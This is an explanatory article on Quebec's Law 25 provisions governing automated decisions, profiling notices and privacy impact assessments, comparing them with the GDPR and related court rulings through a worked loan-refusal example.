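# Quebec's Law 25 and its rules on automated decision-making

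## What Law 25 requires when a decision is automated

Law 25 is the common name for Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, the Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information (formerly Bill 64). Most of it concerns matters such as consent, data breaches and the destruction of old files. A small part covers decisions that a computer system makes about a person with no human taking part, such as when software rejects a job or grant application. Since 22 September 2023, an organisation that makes such a decision has had to tell the person that it was automated, explain it on request, and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

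Law 25 requires organisations that automate decisions to inform the people affected and listen to them, but it leaves organisations free to automate. People disagree about whether these duties protect anyone enough, and much of that disagreement is about the provisions' brief wording.

### Bill 64 and the two statutes it amended

Sonia LeBel, then Quebec's justice minister, introduced the bill on 12 June 2020. The National Assembly adopted it in principle that October and passed it on 21 September 2021, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Laws and Regulations* (2022). The bill received assent the next day.

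The government acted partly because Quebec's privacy statute for businesses, which dated from 1993, was old by 2020. It had been the first of its kind in Canada, according to the law firm BLG's *Proposed amendments to Quebec privacy law* (2020). Another reason was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018 and, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The beginning of a new era for the private sector*, added weight to a decade of calls for reform from businesses, consumers and experts.

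In June 2019 the financial cooperative Desjardins disclosed a breach of its members' data. By November the known number of affected members had grown to all 4.2 million, Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and Quebec's finance minister was promising better protection of personal information. In *Data Protection*, the consumer group Option consommateurs credits the scandal with finally getting the government to act.

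*Projet de loi 64* (Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice, 2020), the government's announcement of the bill, promised citizens full control of their personal information. Its highlights included erasure, breach response and heavier fines, but not automated decisions. The clause on automated decisions seems to have been included as part of the wider European-style package rather than in response to a Quebec case.

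Law 25 amends older statutes, mainly two. One is the Private Sector Act, in full the Government of Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), which binds anyone who collects, holds, uses or communicates personal information in the course of carrying on an enterprise. Its opening sections set no minimum size, so it applies to a corner shop as well as an insurer. It also covers professional orders and political parties, to the extent that other statutes provide.

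The Access Act (Government of Québec, *Loi sur l’accès aux documents des organismes publics*, 1982) binds public bodies: ministries, government agencies, municipalities, school bodies, public colleges, universities and health institutions, but not the courts. A separate statute governs health information held by health and social services bodies. For most other decisions, the relevant provision is section 12.1 of the Private Sector Act for a person refused by a lender or an employer, and section 65.2 of the Access Act for a person refused by a city or a ministry.

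The Commission d'accès à l'information (the Commission), Quebec's regulator for privacy and access to information, oversees both statutes. It exercises oversight functions and acts as an administrative tribunal, according to *L'IA au travail* (2025), its brief to the labour ministry on AI at work. Law 25 gave each role its own vice-chair. The one who heads the oversight division must have expertise in information technology, and the other heads the adjudicative division.

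Apart from a few provisions with dates of their own, the reform took effect in three stages, which the government said would help organisations to comply:

- **22 September 2022.** Businesses had to have a person in charge of personal information (by default whoever holds the highest authority), and both businesses and public bodies had to report serious data breaches and keep a register of breaches.
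- **22 September 2023.** Most of the law arrived on this date, including published governance rules, stricter consent, privacy impact assessments, notice of profiling technology, the duties on automated decisions, and the Commission's power to fine businesses directly.
- **22 September 2024.** People gained the right to receive the computerised information that an organisation had collected from them in a structured, commonly used format.

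### Section 12.1, step by step

The section has three short paragraphs. The first sets out when the rules apply and requires that the person be notified. The second lists what the person can ask for, and the third allows the person to submit observations about the decision to a staff member.

The duties in section 12.1 apply when a business uses personal information to make "a decision based exclusively on an automated processing of such information". The section doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so a one-line spreadsheet rule or a neural network can trigger the duties if it alone determines the decision. The duties cover fully automated approvals as well as refusals.

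The government has published a test for public bodies, the Government of Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*. It was written for section 65.2, but the trigger there is the same. It has four questions:

1. Does someone or something make a decision about a natural person?
2. Will the decision have effects on that person, such as the grant or refusal of a loan, a job or a place at a school?
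3. Does the decision rest on personal information?
4. Does it rest exclusively on automated processing, with no human intervention that has a real impact on it?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the section does not apply to the decision. The second question is the government's interpretation, as neither section contains a requirement about effects. It is a sensible way to exclude trivial decisions, such as the order in which a website lists its products, but a court could read the text more widely. The fourth question matters most in practice. How much a human must contribute before a decision stops being "exclusively" automated is contested, as it is under the GDPR.

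The business must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it tells them the decision itself. The amendments collected in the National Assembly of Québec's *Bill 64* show that the bill first required notice "at the time of or before the decision", and that members replaced this in committee with the present wording in both statutes. A business whose system refuses an application at midnight can therefore send the notice later with the refusal letter, instead of having to send it by midnight.

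Law 25 does not require applicants to be warned beforehand that a decision will be automated, so someone may learn this only after the decision has gone against them.

The first paragraph requires the business to tell the person only that the decision was based exclusively on automated processing. It doesn't expressly require the business to add that the person may ask for an explanation or submit observations. For public bodies, the government's guidance lists the right to submit observations as a mandatory part of the notice, along with the information needed to use it, such as the employee's contact details. That seems the better reading for businesses too, since people are unlikely to use an opportunity they don't know about. Before the section took effect, IAB Canada (2022), a trade association for online advertising, similarly advised its members to tell people clearly how to ask questions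 or give feedback about the automated process.

**The explanation.** On request, the business must inform the person of three things:

1. the personal information that it used to make the decision;
2. "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision";
3. the right to have that personal information corrected.

The words "that led to the decision" tie the explanation to one person's result, so a general account of how the system works would fall short. The Act doesn't define "factors" or "parameters", but a natural reading is that factors are what the system took into account, such as income, and parameters are the settings it applied to them, such as a cut-off or a weight. According to the government's guidance, the explanation is meant to let the person understand the decision and the grounds for it, which suggests that it should be in plain language.

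The third item is a little odd, because the person has to ask before being told of a right that would help them most if they already knew about it. Section 8 reduces this problem by requiring a business to mention the rights of access and rectification when it collects information from someone. Section 11 also helps, because it requires a business to ensure that information is up to date and accurate when it uses it to decide about someone, and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. A person who asks after six months should therefore still be able to get an answer, though section 12.1 itself sets no deadline for the business to give one.

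**Observations.** The business must give the person the opportunity to submit observations to a member of its staff who is "in a position to review the decision". The choice of employee is the main safeguard, and a call-centre agent who can log a complaint but can't reopen a file doesn't meet the requirement. The person can submit observations without first asking for an explanation, though they will often be guessing at the reasons for the decision.

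The section doesn't give people a right to refuse an automated decision or to insist that a human make the initial decision. It doesn't exclude any category of decision from automation. It also doesn't expressly require the reviewer to reply within a set time, give reasons, or change the outcome, even when the person's observations are convincing.

Section 12.1 as adopted contains no right to object to automated processing, although BLG listed a "right to object to automatic processing" among the new individual rights when the bill appeared. Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, wanted stronger guarantees than the law now provides. Its recommendations on the bill, in *La protection des renseignements personnels n’est pas qu’une affaire de vie privée*, included ones on the right to contest an automated decision and the right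 to demand human intervention. The adopted text instead gives people a chance to be heard after the decision, which is weaker than either right.

### Section 65.2 and public bodies

Section 65.2 applies to public bodies, while section 12.1 applies to persons carrying on an enterprise. Otherwise the two match almost word for word. They apply under the same condition and require the same notice, three items of information on request, and opportunity to submit observations.

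As introduced, the bill had no paragraph on observations in section 65.2, so a person refused by a ministry would have had a right to an explanation but no right to respond to it. The committee added the paragraph. Section 12.1, which covers businesses, appears to have had its version from the beginning, since the committee changed only the timing of the notice in that section. The amendment removed a gap that would have let people respond to a bank's automated loan decision but not to a ministry's automated decision.

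The French text of section 65.2, which has the same legal force as the English, describes the employee as "en mesure de réviser la décision". *Réviser* can mean to revise as well as to review. That supports the view that the employee must have the power to change the decision, though not necessarily a duty to use it.

The surrounding rules differ slightly between public bodies and businesses. According to the government's guidance, a public body's information must be complete as well as accurate and up to date, but section 11 of the Private Sector Act does not include the word "complete". The difference could matter to someone whose file is accurate but omits relevant facts. Only businesses are subject to the fines that the Commission can impose without going to court.

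### A refused loan

Suppose Nadia applies online to a Quebec finance company for a five-year loan of $18,000. The company's system decides without any employee looking at the file. It adds up her monthly commitments, including the payment on the new loan, divides the total by her monthly income, and refuses the application if the ratio is above 44%.

The first column of figures shows what the system had. The other two show what it would have found with one item changed.

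| Monthly figures | As the system had them | Without the car loan | With child support counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,500 | $4,500 | $5,100 |
| Rent | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Car loan | $410 | none | $410 |
| Credit card | $190 | $190 | $190 |
| New loan | $365 | $365 | $365 |
| Total commitments | $2,215 | $1,805 | $2,215 |
| Debt ratio | 49.2% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Result | Refused | Passes | Passes |

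If the system refuses an applicant on Monday night and the company emails her on Tuesday morning, the notice that the decision was automated must reach her no later than that email. A single sentence saying that an automated system used her personal information to refuse the application, and that no employee took part, would satisfy the text of the law. A good notice would also tell her that she can ask for an explanation and name the credit officer who will receive her observations.

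Nadia asks why the lender refused her application. Telling her that it "did not meet our lending criteria" would be inadequate, because that identifies none of the information used and gives no reason she could check. "Your debt ratio was too high" is better because it names the main factor, but it is still not enough without the figures behind the ratio and the limit she exceeded.

An adequate answer would list the income and the four commitments, and give the ratio of 49.2% and the limit of 44%. It would also state that exceeding the limit was the only ground for refusal, and tell her that she can have errors corrected. In a system with a single rule, the limit is the parameter that led to the refusal, and it is hard to see what else "parameter" could mean, though the company might prefer to keep the 44% secret for fear that applicants will adjust what they declare to meet it. With a model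 that weighs 200 variables, the argument would be about the word "principal", because the company would have to pick out the few that most affected the result.

The full answer shows Nadia that the system counted a car loan she paid off last month. She can have this error corrected. The corrected ratio is 40.1%, which passes. Section 12.1 doesn't expressly require the company to run the application again, but refusing would be hard to defend because section 11 required the information to be accurate when the company used it.

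If the false entry came from a credit bureau, section 19 of the Private Sector Act also requires a lender that consults a credit report to tell her how to see it and have it rectified. If she asks, the lender must give her the report's content and tell her that it based the refusal on the report. These duties apply whether a machine or a human made the decision, but section 12.1 would not apply if a loan officer had weighed the 49.2% and reached her own conclusion.

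Suppose instead that the car loan is real, but that Nadia receives $600 a month in child support and the online form had no box for it. Every figure in the file is accurate, so correction doesn't help her. She can still submit observations, so she writes to the credit officer and attaches proof of the payments. The officer can count the support, which lowers the ratio to 43.4%, and approve the loan. The officer could also make an exception to the limit, ask for a guarantor, or offer a smaller sum. Or the officer can read the letter, decide that company policy counts employment income only, and uphold the refusal, in which case Nadia has no further claim under section 12.1.

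## Is it enough to be informed and heard? Quebec's rule and the GDPR

A lender that explains its figures to Nadia, reads her letter and upholds the refusal has done everything section 12.1 expressly requires. Some people think the section should require no more, while others think it gives her too little protection against a company that writes the rules, holds the data and chooses who reviews the file.

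### Supporters and critics of the present rule

Supporters of Quebec's rule want useful automation to stay lawful. An automated lender can answer in seconds and apply the same limit to everyone, and a ban meant to prevent its mistakes would also stop its correct decisions. When a decision is wrong, the person learns that a machine made it, can find out why, and can reach an employee who can change it. The National Assembly passed the section without a right to refuse automated decisions, which fits this view.

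Industry guidance takes the same position. IAB Canada's *Automated Processing/Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* (2022) called for "pragmatic, reasonable" interpretations that businesses can put into practice. It advised them to focus on decisions with a material, direct or significant impact, such as refusing someone a product after assessing their finances or health, and not on decisions such as how to route a call. Under the guidance, a business could start by using its existing complaints procedure to hear observations. It would not have to change its automated process in response, but it should consider recording the feedback and explaining the outcome of its review. The guidance also recommended warning applicants before the decision, which the statute does not require.

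IAB Canada's advice to concentrate on advanced technologies such as machine learning is hard to reconcile with the law's section on automated decisions, which mentions no particular technology. *Law 25*, a guide from the advisory firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, applies the rule even to a simple filter that rejects every CV showing less than a minimum number of years' experience.

Quebec's own regulator is among the critics. In *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), its five-year report on the privacy and access statutes, the Commission accepts that Law 25 brought Quebec up to the European Union's standard, which it considers currently the most advanced. It objects to the underlying principles, which are more than 50 years old and which the reform left mostly unchanged. Quebec's statutes treat privacy rather like a contract. The organisation discloses what it does, and the person consents,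 asks for access or demands a correction. That suits relationships that people enter knowingly. But organisations now get much of their information about people by observation or inference, and large ones hold so much information about so many people that the Commission doubts individual control can protect privacy well enough.

The Commission also argues that procedural duties to document, notify and assess mostly set the conditions under which a use of personal information counts as legitimate, and do less to limit what organisations may do. It adds that these duties can burden harmless practices while allowing risky ones to go ahead because the organisation followed the steps.

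Section 12.1 fits both descriptions. It requires a business to notify the person, but everything after that depends on the person asking for more information, reading it and writing to the business. The online form that had no box for child support understates the income of every applicant who receives it, not only Nadia's. Each of them can write to the credit officer, and some will get their loan, but the lender can leave the form as it is. No applicant can tell from her own file how many others it affects.

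This argument concerns the law's design, and the Commission doesn't present it as a finding about how section 12.1 has worked. It acknowledges that Law 25 has been fully in force for only a few years and that nobody can yet measure all its effects. It wants to keep the existing statutes and have a public debate about adding to them. The options include explicit prohibitions, duties for dominant organisations and earlier controls on technologies, partly modelled on product safety law. The Commission recommends only considering prohibitions, and that recommendation doesn't single out automated decisions. None of its privacy recommendations would create a right to refuse an automated decision. According to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026* (2026), the minister tabled the report on 11 June 2026, and a parliamentary committee is to study it and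 hear from interested people.

The Ligue des droits et libertés (2024), a Quebec civil liberties group, insisted in a brief on the public service that people be able to object to automated decision-making, in addition to the duties of transparency and explanation. It was answering a question about decisions that authorities automate partly or completely, whereas section 65.2 covers only complete automation.

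### Does a clerk's approval take a decision outside the rule?

Section 12.1 applies only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. Suppose Nadia's lender has a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal before the email goes out. If that click makes the decision a human one, the lender owes her nothing under that section.

On the government's reading, a token click by a person doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated. Its checklist for public bodies includes whether a human intervention had real repercussions on the decision. A government web page, quoted in the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Algorithmic Scoring And The CJEU Decision On Shufa* (2024), more explicitly describes a solely automated decision as one where "no human has exerted significant control over the decision", and adds that section 65.2 still applies after a minor intervention with no real impact. Raymond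 Chabot Grant Thornton similarly tells businesses that the duties end once a person intervenes significantly.

These formulas don't quite match. Suppose the clerk notices that the system read an income of $5,400 as $4,500, and corrects it. The correction has a real impact on the result, but the clerk hardly controls the decision, because the system still applies the limit by itself. A test of "repercussions" might take this decision outside the rule, whereas a test of "control" would keep it inside. The second result seems right, since the clerk only corrected an input.

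An earlier Fasken bulletin, written while Bill 64 was pending, described a case at the other end of the range, in which a system only gives a report to a bank employee, who then decides on the loan. The firm thought the rule would not cover this, which must be correct if the employee really decides. But an employee who weighs the report can be hard to tell from one who just clicks "confirm", since both may have the same job title and screen. In their guidelines on the GDPR, European regulators ask whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, and whether they consider all the relevant data.

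The time spent on each decision is also good evidence. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, too little to read much of a loan file. How often the clerk overrules the system is weaker evidence, because even a careful reviewer will seldom have reason to overrule an accurate system.

IAB Canada suggested a different test, under which "exclusively" means that no human intervenes before the automated processing is applied. When a human intervenes is a poor guide to who made the decision. Taken literally, the test would let a business avoid the duties by having an employee type a paper form into the system, and it would keep the duties in place even if an employee thoroughly reconsidered the decision afterwards.

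Order does matter when a decision has several stages. Suppose an employer's filter rejects 400 of 500 CVs and a recruiter reads the other 100 with care. The filter alone made the decision for the 400 rejected applicants, so they should get the notice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a harder case in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. As Fasken recounts, she asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the elements it had counted and their values as trade secrets. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score had a determining role because a poor one almost always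 led to a refusal.

The Court found that the decision was made at an earlier stage, when the software worked alone, so it was solely automated whatever the bank's staff did later. The Court did not rule that "solely" means "mainly". One of its reasons was that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders don't usually know how an agency calculates one.

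Quebec has the same gap, but the French text might let a court close it. Section 65.2, which applies to public bodies, and section 12.1 both cover the use of personal information "afin que soit rendue une décision" (so that a decision is made). Neither specifies who makes the decision, so the phrase could cover a credit agency whose score determines the lender's decision. However, the English version of section 12.1, "to render a decision", suggests that the organisation using the information must also make the decision. The notice deadline suggests the same, because the organisation must give notice by the time it tells the person of the decision, and a credit agency doesn't normally tell a loan applicant anything.

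No Quebec ruling appears to have settled what "exclusively" means. In March 2024, Fasken found no conclusive answer in the parliamentary debates or the Commission's guidelines. It noted that the government had not adopted the European approach, but thought the courts might. The Commission's 2026 recommendations don't propose a definition either.

The government's interpretation, which doesn't bind a court, is that the duties still apply when a clerk approves an automated result without thinking. They probably don't apply when a clerk relies heavily on a score but does consider the file. Critics have more reason to worry about this second case, because the applicant gets a human decision-maker but the section no longer entitles her to learn how much the score counted.

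### The right to refuse

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a person has to invoke this right or whether the article prohibits such decisions outright, a controversy De Cooman examines in a commentary on the SCHUFA judgment. In that judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

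The table compares the two regimes. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR contain its rules on notice and explanation.

| | Quebec (sections 12.1 and 65.2) | GDPR (Articles 13 to 15 and 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling |
| Effect on the person | No requirement in the text; government guidance looks for some effect | Legal effect, or a similarly significant one |
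| Default rule | Automation allowed | Automation prohibited |
| Exceptions | None needed | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent |
| Notice | By the time the person learns of the decision | When collecting data from the person; normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere |
| Explanation | On request: the information used, and the reasons, principal factors and parameters | In the notice and on request: meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
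| Human review | Observations to an employee who can review the decision | For contract and consent: human intervention, a chance to give a view, and a right to contest. For legal authorisation: safeguards in the authorising law |

Quebec's rule covers more decisions than the GDPR's because it has no significance threshold. Suppose an insurer's system adds $4 a month to a customer's premium. The Government of Québec lists an impact on someone's financial situation as an example of an effect, so the increase would probably fall under Quebec's rule. Under the GDPR, the insurer could argue with some force that $4 is not significant. IAB Canada advises focusing on significant impacts. In practice, that would add the European threshold to a statute that omits it, so a business that follows the advice is taking a legal risk.

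Quebec's right to be heard is also more uniform because it applies to every decision the section covers, while the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision depend on which exception the organisation uses.

The GDPR sets stricter limits than Quebec's law on when an organisation may automate a decision. A European organisation needs an exception before it automates a significant decision, and without one the decision is unlawful even if the organisation explains it. The GDPR adds further restrictions when such decisions rest on sensitive data, such as health information. A Quebec organisation must follow the general rules, including the rule that it use only necessary information, but section 12.1 doesn't require it to justify automating.

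It is less clear how much this would help someone like Nadia. A European lender could ask for her explicit consent on the application form, or argue that the automated decision was necessary for the loan contract. If either approach worked, she would be roughly where she is in Quebec, but with an express right to contest the refusal. The prohibition matters more where the exceptions are hard to use. For instance, a public authority will often need a law that authorises the automation and provides safeguards, so legislators have to consider the matter first. Quebec's Access Act doesn't require such a law before a ministry automates a decision.

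The meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception is also disputed, since a lender could nearly always have had a human decide instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to resolve this in favour of organisations as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the draft, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The draft also reworded Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, but kept the same three grounds. It needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. The proposal would bring the European rule closer to Quebec's for loans and other contracts.

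A right to refuse is also an odd remedy for the problem that the Quebec regulator describes, because it is one more form of individual control. People would have to know about it and dare to use it, and an applicant who needs money quickly may well accept whatever process the lender offers. The GDPR's consent exception has the same weakness. Someone who insisted on a human might still gain nothing, because a loan officer who applies the 44% limit to the same figures will also reject the application. A prohibition that applies without anyone invoking it answers the Commission's criticism better, if its exceptions are narrow. But it would also stop automated decisions that the people affected are happy with, unless the law limited it to particular uses.

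### How much explanation, and what about trade secrets?

The GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" sounds more general than Quebec's "reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The European Court narrowed the difference on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the company had assessed her.

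The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Telling Nadia that she would have passed without the car loan would be an explanation of this kind.

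Under the judgment, a company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. A country may not have a rule that generally denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

IAB Canada took a view more favourable to business, telling organisations that they need not disclose proprietary information, or "secret sauce", as long as they explain the principal factors or parameters. Section 12.1 contains no exception for trade secrets, though the guidance may be right that a business can withhold its source code, since the section doesn't require that much detail. The conflict arises when the secret is itself a principal parameter, like the 44% limit. The guidance would in effect let the lender decide what to withhold, while the European approach leaves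 that decision to someone independent. European judgments don't bind Quebec courts, but this part of the reasoning would be easy to apply in Quebec because the Commission already acts as a tribunal.

The guidance also suggests that a business can generally list types of information, such as "financial history", and give more detail when the decision has more impact. But the section calls for "the personal information" used. A list of types would not have shown Nadia that the system had counted a loan she had already paid off. IAB Canada partly concedes this by adding that the answer must be clear enough for the person to know whether the information is accurate.

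The European duty to inform people about consequences is broader. Fasken pointed out in its bulletin on the pending Bill 64 that the GDPR requires information about the envisaged consequences of the processing, and that the bill did not. The consequence is obvious when a loan is refused, but it may not be when an insurer assigns a customer a risk rating and uses it again at each renewal.

### The federal bill

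Canada's federal government is also trying to replace its privacy statute for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). On 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, the federal minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), this is the third attempt in six years, after Bills C-11 and C-27 failed to pass.

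In late August, the Parliament of Canada still listed Bill C-36 at second reading in the House of Commons. As of July, the bill's page showed no debate at that stage. Rijo (2026) wrote in September that the bill's fate depended on the fall session, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*.

Bill C-27, one of the failed bills, offered an alternative to "exclusively". It defined an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so it would have covered a system even if a clerk clicked to approve the result or a loan officer carefully considered the score. People could have requested an explanation of any prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. C-27 would therefore have covered more uses of automation than Quebec's rule but, like the GDPR, would have required a more significant effect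 on the person.

Even if C-36 passes, it will change little for most Quebec businesses. *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new act, like PIPEDA, would not apply to activities within a province whose privacy law is substantially similar. Quebec's law has that status under PIPEDA. The new act would apply to transfers of personal information across provincial borders and to federally regulated businesses, including banks. Nadia's finance company would stay under section 12.1, but if she applied to a bank instead, her rights might depend on the federal statute.

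## Profiling rules and privacy impact assessments

If a loan officer reads Nadia's debt ratio, thinks it over and refuses her, the lender probably has no obligations to her under section 12.1, because a human made the decision. Two other rules in Law 25 apply regardless of who makes the final decision. Organisations must tell people before they use technology that can profile them, and they must assess the privacy risks of new systems that handle personal information. These rules give people less than section 12.1 does, since Nadia would learn that the lender was profiling her but not why it refused her.

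### Notice of profiling

The official English text of section 8.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act defines profiling as collecting and using personal information to "assess certain characteristics of a natural person". The purposes it mentions include analysing someone's work performance, finances, health, preferences, interests or behaviour. The definition requires neither a decision nor an effect on the person. A lender that calculates a debt ratio is profiling, and so is a shop that guesses from someone's purchases that they have a new baby.

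The duty to inform is narrower than the definition of profiling. It applies when a business collects personal information from the person concerned using technology with functions that can identify, locate or profile them. The business must first tell the person about the technology and the means available to activate those functions. Section 65.0.1 of the Access Act places the same duty on public bodies.

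This duty partly fills a gap in section 12.1, under which an applicant may not learn about the automation until she is told of the refusal. If Nadia's online application feeds a scoring system, the lender should tell her about the profiling before she fills it in, even if an officer will make the decision. IAB Canada's *Transparency* (2022) reads the duty as covering employees and website visitors as well as customers. It suggests a general explanation in the privacy policy and more specific notices, such as pop-ups, where people would not expect the profiling or where it affects them more.

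Section 8.1 applies to information collected "from the person concerned." A credit agency that builds a score from information sent by banks and phone companies collects nothing from the applicant, so the section doesn't seem to require it to tell her anything. The section also gives her no right to see or dispute the profile. To do either, she must rely on her general rights of access and rectification, which apply only if the profile counts as her personal information.

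Notices about profiling, such as pop-ups, also help some people more than others, and people with poor digital access or skills are the least likely to get much from them. Obvia's *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief from a Quebec research observatory on AI and digital technology, warns that these people may also struggle to understand automated decisions and assert their rights.

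### Must profiling be off by default?

Most of the disagreement about section 8.1 concerns the word "activate". The Commission infers from the section that profiling functions must be off until the person does something specific to turn them on. A business could hardly tell people how to activate a function that is already running. The bill's history also supports this reading. The version introduced in 2020 referred to means of deactivating the functions, and legislators changed this to activating them before they passed the bill.

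IAB Canada read the section as a duty to inform. It advised businesses to be clear about which functions are "activated by default", and its sample notice began "By downloading this app, you are going to be profiled". On this reading, a business has to describe a means of activation only if it offers one. IAB Canada recommended considering consent case by case, and favoured an opt-in for profiling that might reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, and for any location tracking while an app is not in active use.

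Section 9.1 gives industry a better argument than the one in the guidance. It expressly requires the privacy settings of technological products offered to the public to provide the highest level of confidentiality by default, and it exempts settings for browser cookies. If legislators had wanted section 8.1 to require profiling to be off by default, they might have written that just as plainly. Reading section 8.1 that way would also undo much of the cookie exemption, because advertisers use cookies largely to profile people.

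However, section 9.1 concerns products with privacy settings, while section 8.1 also covers technology such as software that employers use to monitor staff. The Commission's reading seems to fit the text better, because the industry reading gives the word "activate" very little effect, but a court could decide otherwise.

The difference is small for a loan, because the lender could explain the scoring and ask Nadia to click a button to start it. It is much larger for a service that makes its money by profiling everyone who opens it.

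TikTok is such a service, and the Commission applied its reading to the company in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025). The two regulators conducted the investigation with their counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta and published it on 23 September 2025. TikTok had 14 million monthly users in Canada and gave the regulators a 31-page table of the data it collects about users. It inferred people's interests and habits from what they watched, posted and did in the app, then used this to choose their videos and advertisements. Its software also estimated the age and gender of people in videos from their faces.

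The Commission found that TikTok had breached sections 8, 8.1 and 9.1. New users saw a pop-up with links to the terms and the privacy policy, and had to click "Agree and Continue". The Commission accepted that TikTok's privacy communications, as revised during the investigation, contained the required information, but held that linking to them was not enough because people were unlikely to read them before the collection began. Except for certain functions for minors, TikTok also left identification, location and profiling on by default, and its settings did not provide the highest level of privacy. To reach these findings, the Commission did not have to determine whether choosing an advertisement is a "decision", as it would have under section 12.1.

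TikTok generally disagreed, arguing that section 9.1 was modelled on the GDPR and that its Canadian default settings matched those in the EU. The Commission answered that the two texts differ. The GDPR requires defaults that limit processing to what is necessary for each purpose, which gives a company whose purpose is personalised advertising more latitude than section 9.1 does.

The regulators had recommended that TikTok turn off these functions by default for people in Quebec within six months. TikTok's commitments listed in the report include clearer notices, a "Privacy Settings Check-up" and an end to most ad targeting of under-18s, but not turning the functions off by default. The regulators still recorded the matter as conditionally resolved, so the Commission has, for now, accepted commitments that fall short of its own stated reading of the law.

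In *TikTok Report*, a lawyer's commentary, Young (2025) considers that the Quebec rulings affect all organisations. That seems right, because the reasoning doesn't depend on TikTok's size. The Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) took a similar approach to defaults when it recommended that OpenAI turn off, by default, the ChatGPT setting that lets it train on people's chats.

### Impact assessments

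Under section 3.3 of the Private Sector Act, a business must carry out a privacy impact assessment whenever it plans to buy, build or overhaul an information system or electronic service delivery system that involves personal information. The requirement has no exception for small businesses or low-risk projects, and it applies even if the system makes no decisions. A lender that buys a scoring engine needs an assessment, and so does a company that replaces its payroll software. The Access Act has an equivalent rule for public bodies.

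The business must consult its person in charge of personal information from the start of a project. Under section 3.4, that person may suggest safeguards at any stage, such as training the project's staff or making someone responsible for protective measures. The business doesn't have to accept the suggestions. It must also make sure the new system can give people a portable copy of their information if they ask for one.

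The depth of the assessment must be proportionate to the information's sensitivity, purposes, quantity, distribution and storage medium. A bakery that installs software for cake orders might need a one-page assessment covering names and phone numbers. A lender buying a scoring engine should examine which data the engine uses, how accurate they are and who sees the results.

The Act doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. An assessment usually checks the project's legal compliance, evaluates its privacy risks and sets out a plan to reduce them, and the Commission wants the statutes to require all three. A business doesn't have to publish the results or routinely send them to the Commission. Section 3.3 also doesn't set out what happens when the assessment finds a serious risk, whereas the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the regulator if it can't lower a high risk.

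An assessment could still lead the lender to correct its online form before anyone uses it, which section 12.1 can't do. An employee testing the form might notice that it had no box for child support. Adding one would help every applicant who receives support, including those who would never write to a credit officer. But the lender would first have to regard incomplete income figures as a privacy risk. If it didn't, applicants couldn't point out the omission, because they would never see the assessment.

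A scoring system that a lender installed before 22 September 2023 and has never overhauled probably doesn't need a privacy impact assessment. Lowering the debt limit in an existing system from 44% to 40% probably doesn't count as an overhaul, although it would change the result for many applicants.

The table shows how the three rules would probably apply to businesses. It assumes that each system is new.

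| Situation | Explanation and observations (12.1) | Notice of profiling (8.1) | Impact assessment (3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses an online loan application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer considers the software's score and decides | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A credit agency scores someone using other companies' data | Unsettled | Probably not | Yes |
| An app profiles its users to choose advertisements | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

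### The Val-des-Cerfs school tool

In November 2018 the newspaper La Presse reported that the Val-des-Cerfs school board had developed an algorithm to identify grade 6 pupils at high risk of dropping out over the next three years. The Commission d'accès à l'information (2022) opened an investigation on its own initiative and issued its decision on 9 November 2022. The tool was meant to help school staff decide which pupils needed support, so section 65.2 probably does not cover this kind of case.

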